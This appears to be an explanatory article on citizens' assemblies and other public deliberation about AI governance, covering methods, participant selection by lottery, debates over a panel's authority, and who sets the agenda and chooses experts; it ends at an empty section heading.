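# Citizens' assemblies and public participation in AI risk governance

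## What public deliberation on AI is

Public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) means asking members of the public to learn about AI, discuss it and say how governments or companies should handle it. Governments, regulators, universities, charities and AI companies have organised such exercises since the late 2010s. They mostly took their methods from other fields, where public bodies had for decades asked small groups of citizens about hospitals, town planning and voting systems.

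The general term for such a group is a mini-public. Its members are ordinary people, chosen to resemble a wider population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report the group's view. An opinion poll also draws a representative sample, but it records what people think on the spot, and they have had little reason to think much about most policy questions. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance" in 1957, because a person with one vote among millions gains almost nothing by studying the issue. In *This Poll Makes You Deliberate*, a Zócalo Public Square column on ballot measures in California, the political scientist James Fishkin argues that people have more reason to study the issue in a discussion group of ten, where each person's voice matters.

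### The main methods

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public of roughly 40 to 200 people that meets over several days and writes recommendations. A citizens' jury is smaller and usually has 12 to 30 people, who hear witnesses and then give a verdict or recommendations.

In a Deliberative Poll, Fishkin's own method, organisers survey a sample, brief the participants, let them discuss the issue and survey them again. They report the change in opinion instead of agreed recommendations. They usually give the same surveys to a control group of comparable people who do not take part in the discussion, to tell whether the discussion changed people's minds or something in that month's news did. In the online version that Zócalo Public Square describes, participants talk by video in groups of ten and agree on questions for panels of opposing experts. Software runs the meeting, limits each turn to 45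 seconds and prompts people who have stayed quiet.

An open consultation invites anyone to send comments, with no sampling and no discussion among respondents. Governments often use open consultations for AI policy, but they are not mini-publics. When the British government planned a new advisory body on AI, the minister responsible, Matt Hancock, encouraged both consumers and technology companies to reply in his foreword to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. Companies can assign staff to write a response, while most consumers will never hear of the consultation. People who answer open calls tend to be older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, according to *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*, a guide for officials from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

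The commissioner of an exercise is the body that orders or pays for it, and it may or may not promise to act on the result. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 OECD study, gives average sizes and lengths calculated from 289 exercises that public authorities commissioned.

| Method | Size | Length | Selection | Output | Typical commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
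| Citizens' assembly | 40 to 200 people (average 90) | 18.8 days over 47 weeks, on average | By lot, balanced to match the population | Detailed recommendations | National or regional government |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 30 people (average 34 with larger panels included) | 4.1 days over five weeks, on average | By lot, balanced to match the population | Verdict or recommendations | Local or regional authority, public agency |
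| Deliberative Poll | Average 226 people | 1.6 days, on average | Random sample, usually with a control group | Opinions before and after | University, sometimes a government |
| Open consultation | No limit | No meetings; a deadline for comments | Anyone who chooses to reply | Separate comments | Ministry or regulator |

The average for assemblies rests on only six cases, all in Canada and Ireland. The average for juries is high because Česnulaitytė counts them together with the larger panels common in Canada and Australia. Everyday usage is even looser. British authorities ran many citizens' juries around 2000, and the method gained a poor reputation. Probably for that reason, when interest returned in the late 2010s, organisers often called a jury an "assembly". An event's title is therefore a weak guide to how long its members spent on the question.

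### Where the methods came from

Athenian democracy gave public tasks to citizens drawn by lot, a practice called sortition. Its modern revival began in 1971, when Ned Crosby, an American then writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics, designed the citizens' jury. In the same decade, Peter Dienel developed the planning cell at the University of Wuppertal in Germany. In a planning cell, several groups of about 24 people work in parallel, often on a town planning question, and talk without a facilitator. Having no facilitator saves money, but confident speakers may take over.

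The Danish Board of Technology followed in 1987 with the consensus conference, which was meant for new technology from the start. About 16 citizens prepare questions over a weekend, put them to a panel of scientists, practitioners and policymakers, and then write recommendations that all of them can accept. In 1999 a consensus conference on gene technology in food recommended creating a government office to oversee the labelling of modified products and charging the companies that sell them a licence fee. Fishkin proposed the Deliberative Poll in 1988, taking ideas from Athens and from Gallup's opinion surveys. The first citizens' assembly came in 2004, when the Canadian province of British Columbia wanted a new electoral system that party politicians had not designed for themselves.

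The use of public deliberation grew quickly after 2010. By October 2023 the OECD's database held 733 exercises, according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method.

AI became a subject of public deliberation around 2018. In 2018 the RSA, a British social reform charity, brought non-technical people together with experts to discuss the ethics of AI, in what it called "a relatively novel experiment" (RSA, 2019). Its report *Democratising decisions about technology* describes the citizens' jury, which considered when organisations may properly use automated decision systems. Two more British juries met in early 2019, and AI companies later adopted the idea.

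### One assembly from start to finish

Suppose a national government is drafting rules for benefits offices that want to use AI software to assess claims, and decides to hold a citizens' assembly first. The process would have seven stages: mandate, selection, briefing, discussion, voting, report and reply.

The mandate consists of the question and a statement of what the government will do with the answer. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in another chapter of the OECD's 2020 study, pass on advice from newDemocracy, an Australian foundation, that the question should include the trade-off and fit the decision officials will actually take. So instead of "Should benefits offices use AI?", which invites a yes or a no and hides what is at stake, the ministry asks, "How should benefits offices balance faster decisions against claimants' ability to understand and challenge them?" This question is better,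 but it assumes that the offices will use AI. Whoever wrote it exercised agenda control, the power to decide which question, options, evidence and experts the participants get. The ministry then hires an outside organisation to run the assembly independently. About half the exercises with known timings needed 12 weeks or more of preparation before the first meeting.

The organisers post several thousand invitations to randomly chosen people, then draw 100 members by lot from those who accept, balancing age, gender, region and income.

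Members spend the first weekends on briefings. An advisory group of researchers has assembled the evidence, and officials, software suppliers, welfare lawyers and claimants present their cases and answer questions. Members can also request more information or other speakers. If someone wants to hear from a town that tried such software and dropped it, the organisers need time to find a witness, which is one reason assemblies spread their meetings over many weeks. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that experts appeared in person in 79 per cent of cases, but participants had the right to request information and speakers in only 35 per cent.

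Discussion alternates between small tables and the full room. Trained facilitators try to make sure quiet members speak, and organisers plan the seating so that people hear views unlike their own. Members draft their recommendations at this stage, sometimes by amending proposals that experts brought.

Members normally decide by majority vote, though some organisers pass on only the proposals that more than three quarters of members support. Support is usually high. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which proposes letting citizens' panels decide on the use of personal data, cites a study in which three quarters of proposed policies won over 90 per cent support. Persuasion may explain much of this agreement, but drafting may also explain some of it, since a group can reach agreement by making the wording vaguer.

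The report sets out the recommendations, the votes and often a minority view. Members hand it to the ministry and the organisers publish it.

Nearly all mini-publics are advisory, so the government need not follow their recommendations, but good practice requires it to respond publicly and give reasons for any it rejects. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee examines an assembly's recommendations before the government responds. Officials discussed the recommendations face to face with participants in two thirds of the OECD's cases, but the authority went back to tell participants about its response in only a quarter.

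### The kinds of AI question

The imagined assembly had a fairly easy subject, since most adults can picture themselves waiting for a decision about money. Questions about a single public service are usually this easy to imagine. The two 2019 juries, in Manchester and Coventry, considered four scenarios in which an AI system would make a decision. According to the Jefferson Center, which helped design the juries, the UK's data protection regulator and a health research centre commissioned them to learn how people would weigh a more accurate system against one that could show how it reached its decision. Jurors needed to understand that trade-off, but not how to build the software.

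Participants have more to consider when they deliberate on a law or national policy, which covers many uses of AI at once. They have to think about enforcement, cost and people whose circumstances differ from their own, and they have to judge the advice they get. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of government consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, notes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who developed or invested in AI and often have a direct interest in how the state regulates it. An assembly that draws its witnesses from the same group will often hear from people with the same interest.

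Public deliberation can also address how an AI product should behave. Kyi and colleagues mention "alignment assemblies", organised with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which discussed what the public wants from AI. Participants in this kind of deliberation have to turn their values into guidance that a system can follow in situations they have not anticipated. Unlike a benefits office, which serves one country, a chatbot may have users in most countries, so it is also unclear which population the participants should resemble.

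Catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the hardest subject to put to a mini-public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, identifies two obstacles: some topics would require technical training, and some choices depend on private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. An average assembly also lasts 47 weeks, so the models that witnesses describe on the first weekend may be out of date before it ends.

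The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) advises against deliberation for urgent decisions, national security matters and questions with only two answers. A dispute about whether to halt work on a dangerous model could meet all three criteria. But the advice has exceptions. In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, a yes-or-no question about a hazardous technology. They met for three days and recommended going ahead, and the government did. However, far more was public about the technology than is usual for an unreleased AI model.

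The frontier question also has a non-technical part, which is how much risk is acceptable and what to protect first. Anthis and colleagues turned this into a task for 746 laypeople, who helped divide an AI safety budget among competing priorities. Each person tried three ways of doing it: joining a discussion themselves, letting an AI agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model. Most preferred to take part themselves. However, the other speakers in the discussion were AI agents, so the study falls outside the definition of a mini-public and offers little evidence of how people would persuade one another.

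In an earlier stage of the same work, AI agents representing simulated people wrote free-text policies on swarms of AI systems. The agents agreed at the first opportunity, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget. Humans are likely to be more stubborn, but a commissioner who asks for general principles on AI risk can still expect easy consensus and little guidance.

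### Uptake and legitimation

Uptake and legitimation are the two possible outcomes that matter most in judging these exercises. Uptake is a traceable change in a decision, rule or product that follows from participants' conclusions. Legitimation is the use of a participation exercise to make a decision look approved without letting the exercise affect it. The Korean reactors are a clear case of uptake, because construction depended on the participants' answer. The OECD is referring to legitimation when it warns against asking the public to "rubber stamp" a solution that officials have already chosen.

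Most cases on AI are harder to classify. The UK regulator commissioned the 2019 juries while preparing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions, and ICO's *Project ExplAIn* (2019) presents them as research for that guidance. HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, reported that the results fed into the guidance. That suggests some uptake, but full uptake would mean that the jurors' conclusions changed some passage of the guidance.

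DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped fund the RSA's jury on automated decisions. When the RSA announced the results, it reported 60 per cent opposition to such systems in recruitment and criminal justice. It concluded that public engagement could improve these figures significantly, and that involving citizens before final decisions might prevent a backlash. Citizens do need to be involved early if decision-makers are to act on their recommendations. But an organiser who counts falling opposition as an improvement has partly decided what the public ought to think. The jury may well have served both to give citizens influence and to reduce their opposition.

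The broadest figures on what authorities do with recommendations come from Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who found implementation data for 55 exercises across all subjects. In 76 per cent of them the authority carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 per cent it carried out none. These figures may overstate the exercises' influence. The 55 are under a fifth of the cases in the study, and authorities that carried out recommendations are probably more likely to keep records. The study included only exercises whose commissioners had agreed to respond. The count also includes any recommendations that officials had meant to carry out anyway.

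## Choosing participants by lot, and the authority it is said to give

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, not elected. When organisers ask a government to take a panel of 40 or 100 people seriously, they usually argue that the lottery gave everyone a chance of being chosen and produced a panel that resembles the country's population. How far either claim is true depends on how the organisers ran the draw.

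Ideally, organisers would pick members directly from the population and all of them would accept, but most people decline. Typical response rates are between 2 and 5 per cent, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Organisers therefore draw the panel from the people who accept a random invitation, using quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of members for each group. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, for instance. Without quotas, the panel would tend to contain too many graduates, because they accept more often than other people.

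Deciding whom to invite can be complicated too. German municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers have to pick towns before they can pick people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares ways of picking towns, using data from the German assembly on nutrition, whose organisers chose towns separately within 42 subgroups. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers instead.

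### Recruiting 40 people in Switzerland

In November 2025 EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. Its final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives enough figures to follow the recruitment from start to finish.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four days over two weekends. Of those invited, 734 filled in the questionnaire, 177 (about one in 40) offered to attend, and 40 took part.

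The organisers grouped the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position, and set a target for each group. They then held a lottery in which each volunteer was given a weight. This made the targets likely to be met but did not guarantee them, as quotas would have. When someone dropped out before the start, the organisers drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way.

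| | Questionnaire respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree from a university or university of applied sciences | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Political left (0 to 3 on a scale of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The political figures leave out people who skipped that question.

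The effect of the weights is clearest for education. About 87 of the 177 volunteers were graduates, and they got 15 of the 40 seats. The other 90 or so volunteers got 25. On average, a graduate therefore had about a 17 per cent chance of taking part, and a non-graduate about 28 per cent. (These chances are calculated from the final membership, so they include the effect of refusals.) The lottery was deliberately unequal, because equal chances would have given graduates about half the seats.

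The other corrections were weaker. Vaud was overrepresented among the volunteers, probably because the assembly met there. The EPFL AI Center does not list canton among the traits used to weight the draw, and the small canton of Jura had eight members while Neuchâtel, with more than twice as many people, had three. The political right also made up a smaller share of the volunteers than of the respondents. The draw recovered some of the difference, but the 8.1 per cent in the table is three people. One more would have raised it by almost three points, so a few refusals can undo the weighting in an assembly of 40.

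Organisers cannot set quotas for some traits, because a quota requires an answer from each volunteer and a reliable figure for the whole population. Official statistics supply that figure for age, sex and education, but they do not record how many people are curious about AI, afraid of it, or comfortable speaking in front of strangers. EPFL's questionnaire asked how familiar people were with AI. But everyone who answered had been willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to the other 6,266 people who got the letter. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little, and that short deadlines also reduced participation.

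Quotas also do not control which members of a group turn up. The 25 members without a degree matched the target for education, but each had given up two weekends to talk about AI, which most people without a degree would not do. The members also voted regularly, and most had enough money or more than enough. It is hard to say which way this self-selection pushes an assembly's conclusions, since enthusiasts and worried people both have a reason to come. People who do not care about AI or cannot get the time off are the most likely to be missing.

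### How the algorithms draw a panel

A fair draw is difficult because each volunteer counts towards several quotas at once. If education were the only quota, EPFL could have drawn 15 people at random from the 87 graduates and 25 from the 90 others. But a young woman with a degree who lives in Vaud fills a place in four categories, and the other members have to fit the places that remain. Even finding one panel that satisfies every quota is an NP-hard problem, one of a class for which no known method is fast in all cases.

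Older programs dealt with this by choosing people one at a time, at each step avoiding anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. They usually found a valid panel, but nobody had checked what chance each volunteer had of being on it. Flanigan and colleagues checked this for LEGACY, the program then used by the Sortition Foundation, a British recruitment organisation. They ran LEGACY 10,000 times on each of the volunteer pools from ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4 per cent, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent.

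The people LEGACY almost never picked had many traits that were too common in the pool. Such people are also more likely to volunteer, but Flanigan and colleagues calculated that this could not make up for the unluckiest volunteer's low odds. In the median assembly, that volunteer's chance of selection was over 100 times smaller than the average. To compensate, this person would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible if the average citizen accepts 2 per cent of the time.

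LEXIMIN, the algorithm they proposed instead, works with whole panels. Suppose the program will draw panel *P* with probability λ(*P*). The chance that volunteer *i* gets a seat is then

π(*i*) = the sum of λ(*P*) over all the panels *P* that include *i*.

These chances add up to the number of seats, so one volunteer's chance can rise only if someone else's falls. LEXIMIN chooses the probabilities λ to make the lowest π(*i*) as high as the quotas allow. It breaks ties by maximizing the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on.

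A typical pool has too many valid panels for any computer to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for the valid panel that would improve the lottery most, usually one containing people whose chances are still low. It adds that panel, recalculates, and repeats until no further panel would help. The resulting lottery is provably the fairest possible, and the program draws a single panel from it. For the pool of 1,727, this took 67 minutes on a laptop and raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Across the ten assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had between 26 and 65 per cent of the average chance.

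The method also lets organisers hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and picked one with lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels they were on.

This fairness applies only among volunteers. If EPFL had used LEXIMIN, the 177 volunteers would have had chances as equal as its targets allowed, but the other 6,823 people who received a letter would still have had no chance of being selected.

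LEXIMIN's final lottery contains only a few panels, so some volunteers may always be drawn together and others never together. Many other lotteries would give each volunteer the same chance as LEXIMIN's does, and which one the organisers get depends on details of the software. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) addresses these weaknesses by giving every valid panel the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel meets them all, which is easy to explain to a politician but would take far too long. The paper's program gets the same result mainly by counting valid panels, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Individual chances are less equal than with LEXIMIN, but more equal than with LEGACY.

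To test how well panels represent traits that organisers cannot set quotas for, De Azevedo and Gölz hid one category, such as age, from the selection program and checked whether the panels still met its quotas. Panels drawn by their method met the hidden quotas more often than panels drawn by LEXIMIN and similar algorithms. A more random draw therefore gives some protection to groups that nobody thought to list. But it cannot add people who never volunteered, so if nearly everyone in the pool finds AI interesting, nearly everyone on the panel will too.

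### When members drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never arrive. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble!*, compared dropout rates in 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often. Organisers already find several of these groups hard to recruit.

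Organisers usually keep alternates on standby, and some select a whole duplicate panel. Assos and colleagues proposed a program that estimates from past assemblies how likely each member is to drop out, simulates 300 sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas across all of them. In simulations where the estimates were correct, a list of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as choosing replacements from the entire pool after seeing who was missing. The method did less well on actual dropouts from three American assemblies. In two of them, a version that treated every member as equally likely to leave did better, which suggests that the estimates were poor. Organisers had recorded different traits at different assemblies, so only seven of the 25 datasets could be used for the estimates.

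Assos and colleagues also note that their method chooses alternates without any randomness, so someone could reach the assembly because a program selected them as the best replacement, despite the effort made to keep the original draw fair. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, avoid this by choosing a panel at the outset that can tolerate losing some members, while keeping every volunteer's chance of selection between limits that the organisers set. Narrower limits are likely to leave the panel further from its quotas. EPFL chose replacements at random, but that works only if people withdraw early enough for the organisers to find someone else.

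### The case for letting a panel speak for the public

Fishkin, the inventor of the Deliberative Poll, thinks an assembly's conclusions deserve special weight if its members resemble the population. He reasons that they start out with the public's opinions, so their discussion shows what the public would think if it had the time and information. He also argues that a random draw respects political equality because it gives everyone the same chance of a seat.

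Fishkin gives the example of a 2011 Deliberative Poll on pensions in Japan in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020). The government was considering a move to individual private funds, and ordinary polls put support at almost 70 per cent. In the Deliberative Poll, support fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. Support for raising the consumption tax to pay for the existing system rose. Fishkin reports that the government's eventual solution followed the same logic, but this does not show that the poll caused it.

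The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further. In a 2017 essay, *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, she warned that deliberative democracy might fail along with elected government if its supporters tied the two too closely. Her book *Open Democracy* (2020) describes a system that gives randomly selected citizens a central place that elected politicians now hold. Its main institution is the "open mini-public", a large assembly chosen by lot that can take up any subject. Other citizens can put items on its agenda and contribute through an online platform, and the most important questions go to a referendum. Landemore argues that elections favour people who are exceptional in some way, whereas a lottery opens power to everyone.

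Her critics in a 2022 symposium, *'Representing and Being Represented in Turn'*, by Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues, mostly liked the book but doubted that a lottery could give an assembly so much authority. Ethan Leib asked how members whom voters cannot remove would be held to account. Joshua Cohen noted that Landemore's real examples, from France and Iceland, all took place with the permission of elected institutions and might have gone differently without it. Christopher Achen raised the problem of self-selection, which is visible in EPFL's figures. Daniela Cammack, a specialist in Greek political thought, agreed with Landemore that Athenians saw bodies chosen by lot as acting on behalf of the city. But Athens also had an assembly that any citizen could attend. If everyone who wants to take part can do so, Cammack argued, it is reasonable to assume that those who stay at home accept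 others deciding for them. The same assumption cannot be made about a lottery, because most people who would have liked to take part are never invited.

Landemore applied her argument to AI in a 2023 *Fortune* article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, written with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The article proposed a global assembly to agree on limits for AI, with local assemblies to turn them into policy. Landemore was advising an OpenAI programme on democratic input at the time. Kyi and colleagues propose citizens' panels on personal data, which they call consent assemblies, with more direct authority. If a company wanted to train a generative AI model on people's data, for instance, the panel's decision would stand in for the consent of everyone affected.

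### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this kind of authority is undemocratic, however well organisers run the lottery. She made the argument in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) and developed it in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019).

Lafont observes that supporters of mini-publics call the panel a mirror, because it resembles the public, and call discussion a filter, because it improves the panel's opinions. She grants both claims for the sake of argument but replies that they undermine each other. If the filter works, the members no longer think as the public does, and they cannot claim to speak with its voice. Supporters could drop the mirror claim and defend the panel only because it reaches better decisions, but then there is no obvious reason to insist on ordinary citizens. Experts might decide better still, or the organisers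 could add foreigners to the panel and, as courts do with juries, remove anyone with a personal stake.

The other defence is that citizens can trust the panel because its members are people like them. Lafont accepts that the members are ordinary people who are unlikely to have hidden interests. But the public disagrees about values, and so will any good sample of it. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce. On a divided panel, the minority heard the same witnesses and took part in the same discussions as the majority, but came to the opposite conclusion. A citizen who was not there cannot tell which side she would have joined. She could find out by reading the evidence, but then she would be relying on her own judgement rather than the panel's.

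Lafont calls what such citizens are asked to do "blind deference". In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to her critics, she explains that deference is blind when a citizen has no reason to expect the decision to match what she would have chosen on reflection, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about pensions can therefore follow a party that shares her values without deferring blindly. Lafont also argues that choosing freely to defer does not make the arrangement democratic, since people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later.

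Fishkin replies that people need not follow a panel blindly, since a good one gives reasons that anyone can examine. In Japan, for example, the reason was investment risk. He also points out that a government has to decide something, and will listen either to people who have thought about the question or to people who have not. Similarly, nobody would hold a jury to a vote it took before the trial. His preferred solution is a national "Deliberation Day", on which the state would pay all citizens to join local discussions, so that hardly anyone is left out. He admits that this would be elaborate and expensive, though holding it online with automated moderators would cut the cost.

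Fishkin and Lafont are partly answering different questions. Fishkin asks which version of public opinion a government should use, and he has the better case on that question, because a poll of people who have barely thought about pensions is a poor guide to pension policy. Lafont asks why citizens should regard the outcome as their own. If they examine the panel's reasons, as Fishkin suggests, they are again judging for themselves, which is what Lafont wanted.

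Lafont goes too far when she says that citizens have no more reason to think the majority of a panel shares their values than to think the minority does. If the sample is representative and 70 per cent of it ends up in favour, a citizen who knows nothing else has a 70 per cent chance of being someone who would have ended up in favour too. Lafont comes close to conceding this in her reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, where she agrees that a person who accepts majority rule because it will most often give her what she wants is not deferring blindly. Her argument still has force because people do know other things about themselves. An illustrator may suspect that a panel's majority on AI training data does not see the matter as illustrators do. The estimate also depends on the sample being representative, and a pool that only one in 40 invited people joined is weak evidence of that.

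Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to make decisions, so her objection applies less to most assemblies on AI, which only advise. She recommends some advisory uses. For example, a minority could cite a panel's conclusions to show that informed citizens came to share its view, and so reopen a debate that the majority thought closed. Her objection applies much more strongly to consent assemblies, because the people whose data a company uses would have no later chance to refuse. Lafont also objects to people following a panel's recommendation in a referendum without looking at its reasons. If such votes raised support for a measure from 65 to 80 per cent, she writes, its opponents would face a majority that looked far more convinced than it was.

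### Whether people left out accept the result

Surveys can show whether people who were not chosen accept a panel's decisions but, as Lafont points out, not whether they should. In her replies she examines a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien. Their respondents were more willing to accept an assembly's decision when they saw its members as people like themselves, whether or not they liked the decision. They wanted some members to share their own position on the trait that mattered for the question, rather than just be ordinary citizens, and they also wanted members from the opposing camp. An assembly on AI at work would presumably need to include people whose jobs are at risk, which quotas for age and sex would not guarantee.

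The make-up of a panel also affects how people judge the process. The political scientist Micha Germann tested this in a survey experiment with 1,308 people, reported in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*. Involving a mini-public made decision-making seem considerably more legitimate, but even minor biases in its composition reduced the benefit. This puts organisers who disclose skews, as the EPFL AI Center rightly did for its pool, at a disadvantage, because an assembly that keeps quiet about similar ones may look more legitimate than it is.

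The harder test is whether people accept a decision they dislike. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran an experiment in Ireland, where the public knows citizens' assemblies better than in most countries. When a mini-public's recommendation became law, even after a referendum, respondents thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept an outcome they opposed. The mini-public added less to perceived fairness when parliament or the voters overruled it. Pilet and colleagues (2023) found less encouraging results among citizens who have turned away from politics, a group that organisers often hope to win back. These citizens supported assemblies, but their support depended on expecting a result they would like.

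## Who sets the question and chooses the experts

Even a panel chosen by lottery that closely resembles the country can give a lopsided answer if an interested party has written the question and invited the speakers. Canning Malkin, who has studied agenda-setting in global citizens' assemblies, told the news site Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach these exercises neutrally. In Malkin's view, they limit what the discussion can cover before anyone picks the participants or the experts.

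### A closed agenda and an open one

The commissioner usually writes the question, often with the organisers it has hired. In October 2023, Meta held a Deliberative Poll on AI chatbots with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University. Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics with the Stanford team, according to Democracy Technologies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta also chose the four participating countries, which were Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

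The 1,545 participants discussed and rated 38 prepared proposals, which came with arguments for and against. All the proposals concerned how chatbots behave and how people use them. They covered which sources a chatbot should rely on, whether it may say offensive things, how humanlike it should be and whether users may treat it as a romantic partner.

Whoever writes the options can bias the result through the wording. Three of Meta's proposals would let a chatbot use a person's past conversations. One would do so without telling the user, one after telling them, and one after telling them and offering a way to delete the history. All three give the purpose as the "best user experience", so people see the benefit in the sentence they rate but learn about the loss of privacy only if the briefing or discussion covers it. The option of not telling the user is also unattractive enough to make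 the other two look moderate. The list did include restrictive options, such as standardised answers that do not rely on user data, but every option assumed that the chatbot would exist.

None of the 38 proposals dealt with whether a company should release such a product, or how capable a model it should build. In a room that Democracy Technologies observed, one participant found the idea of romance with a chatbot creepy. A participant who thought nobody should sell companion chatbots could give a low score to the proposal allowing romance, but the score would count as an opinion about how people may use them. Adding a proposal against releasing companion chatbots at all would have taken a few more minutes. As run, the forum can show which kind of chatbot informed people prefer, but not that they want one built, or that they care more about how it behaves than about job losses or dangerous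 capabilities.

Meta's later forums started from similar assumptions. In October 2024, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants discussed how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". That wording leaves little room for people who would rather the agent waited for instructions. An industry-wide forum in November 2025 addressed the broader question of how AI agents should be used. Meta lists a second guiding question for that forum, about where users see the most value in agents, but none about where they see the most harm.

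EPFL's assembly in Lausanne had an open agenda. Members heard from experts and politicians and then identified the issues themselves. They had eight groups of issues by the end of the first weekend and cut these to five on the third day, merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. On the fourth day they wrote proposals. Belgium also left the scope open for the citizens' panel on AI it held during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. Democracy Technologies (2024) reported that the 60 members chose six areas, including health, defence and the environment, at their first meeting.

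An open agenda lets members say that a system should not be built, but it doesn't guarantee that they will consider that option. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI was not among EPFL's five final issues. Members may have thought such a disaster unlikely, cared more about their jobs, or never discussed it, and their list of priorities doesn't show which. A government also can't learn from an open agenda how members would have chosen between two draft laws they never saw. A closed agenda is better for that, and it also lets organisers compare answers across countries and with a control group.

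Organisers can give members a question tied to a real decision and also hold a session, before presenting any options, in which members can propose their own or object to the question. For AI, the commissioner should also have to say in advance whether it would accept "do not build it" as an answer.

### Briefings and witnesses

The organisers or a contractor usually write the briefing, and an advisory board checks it. For Meta's forum, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that had worked on Meta's earlier forums, created the educational materials. It also analysed a sample of the discussions afterwards and used the findings to write recommendations for technology companies, so the same firm influenced both the information participants received and the advice based on their discussions.

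An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. This is a good safeguard if the committee's members disagree with the commissioner and with each other, since each side will notice what the other has left out. But Meta and Stanford did not name the committee's members or the experts, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether any of them were critics of the company.

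Choosing witnesses gives organisers similar power. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, rank selection methods by how much say participants have. They consider it worst for the commissioner to recommend witnesses, and only slightly better for an oversight panel to do so. They prefer participants to choose from a list of candidates or, best of all, to decide for themselves whom to approach.

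In 2016, two citizens' juries on nuclear policy in South Australia let jurors choose witnesses from lists. The first jury, with 50 members, chose from 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. The second, with 350 members, had a list of 200 candidates, 40 of whom jurors had added. *Generative learning*, part of the British charity Involve's standards for citizens' assemblies, also includes letting members choose at least some of the evidence or witnesses.

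Participants can also choose experts badly. At the start they may not know enough to see what they are missing, and they may pick experts who already agree with them. So it makes sense for organisers to choose the first experts and for participants to choose later ones.

Finding witnesses is harder than the ranking suggests. Roberts and colleagues studied three Scottish juries on wind farms. The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and one of the seven came from the board that selected them, because nobody else was available. The organisers had also invited several women, but none could attend. So a panel can end up unbalanced without anyone intending it.

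The time each witness gets also matters. At a British government summit on climate change in 2007, a government speaker had 20 minutes, while speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five each. Nobody presented an opposing argument. A list of speakers would have revealed only part of the problem, so organisers should also publish the timetable and presentations. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022) reviewed 23 mini-publics and recommended that organisers report openly how they find and select experts.

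### Experts with a stake in AI

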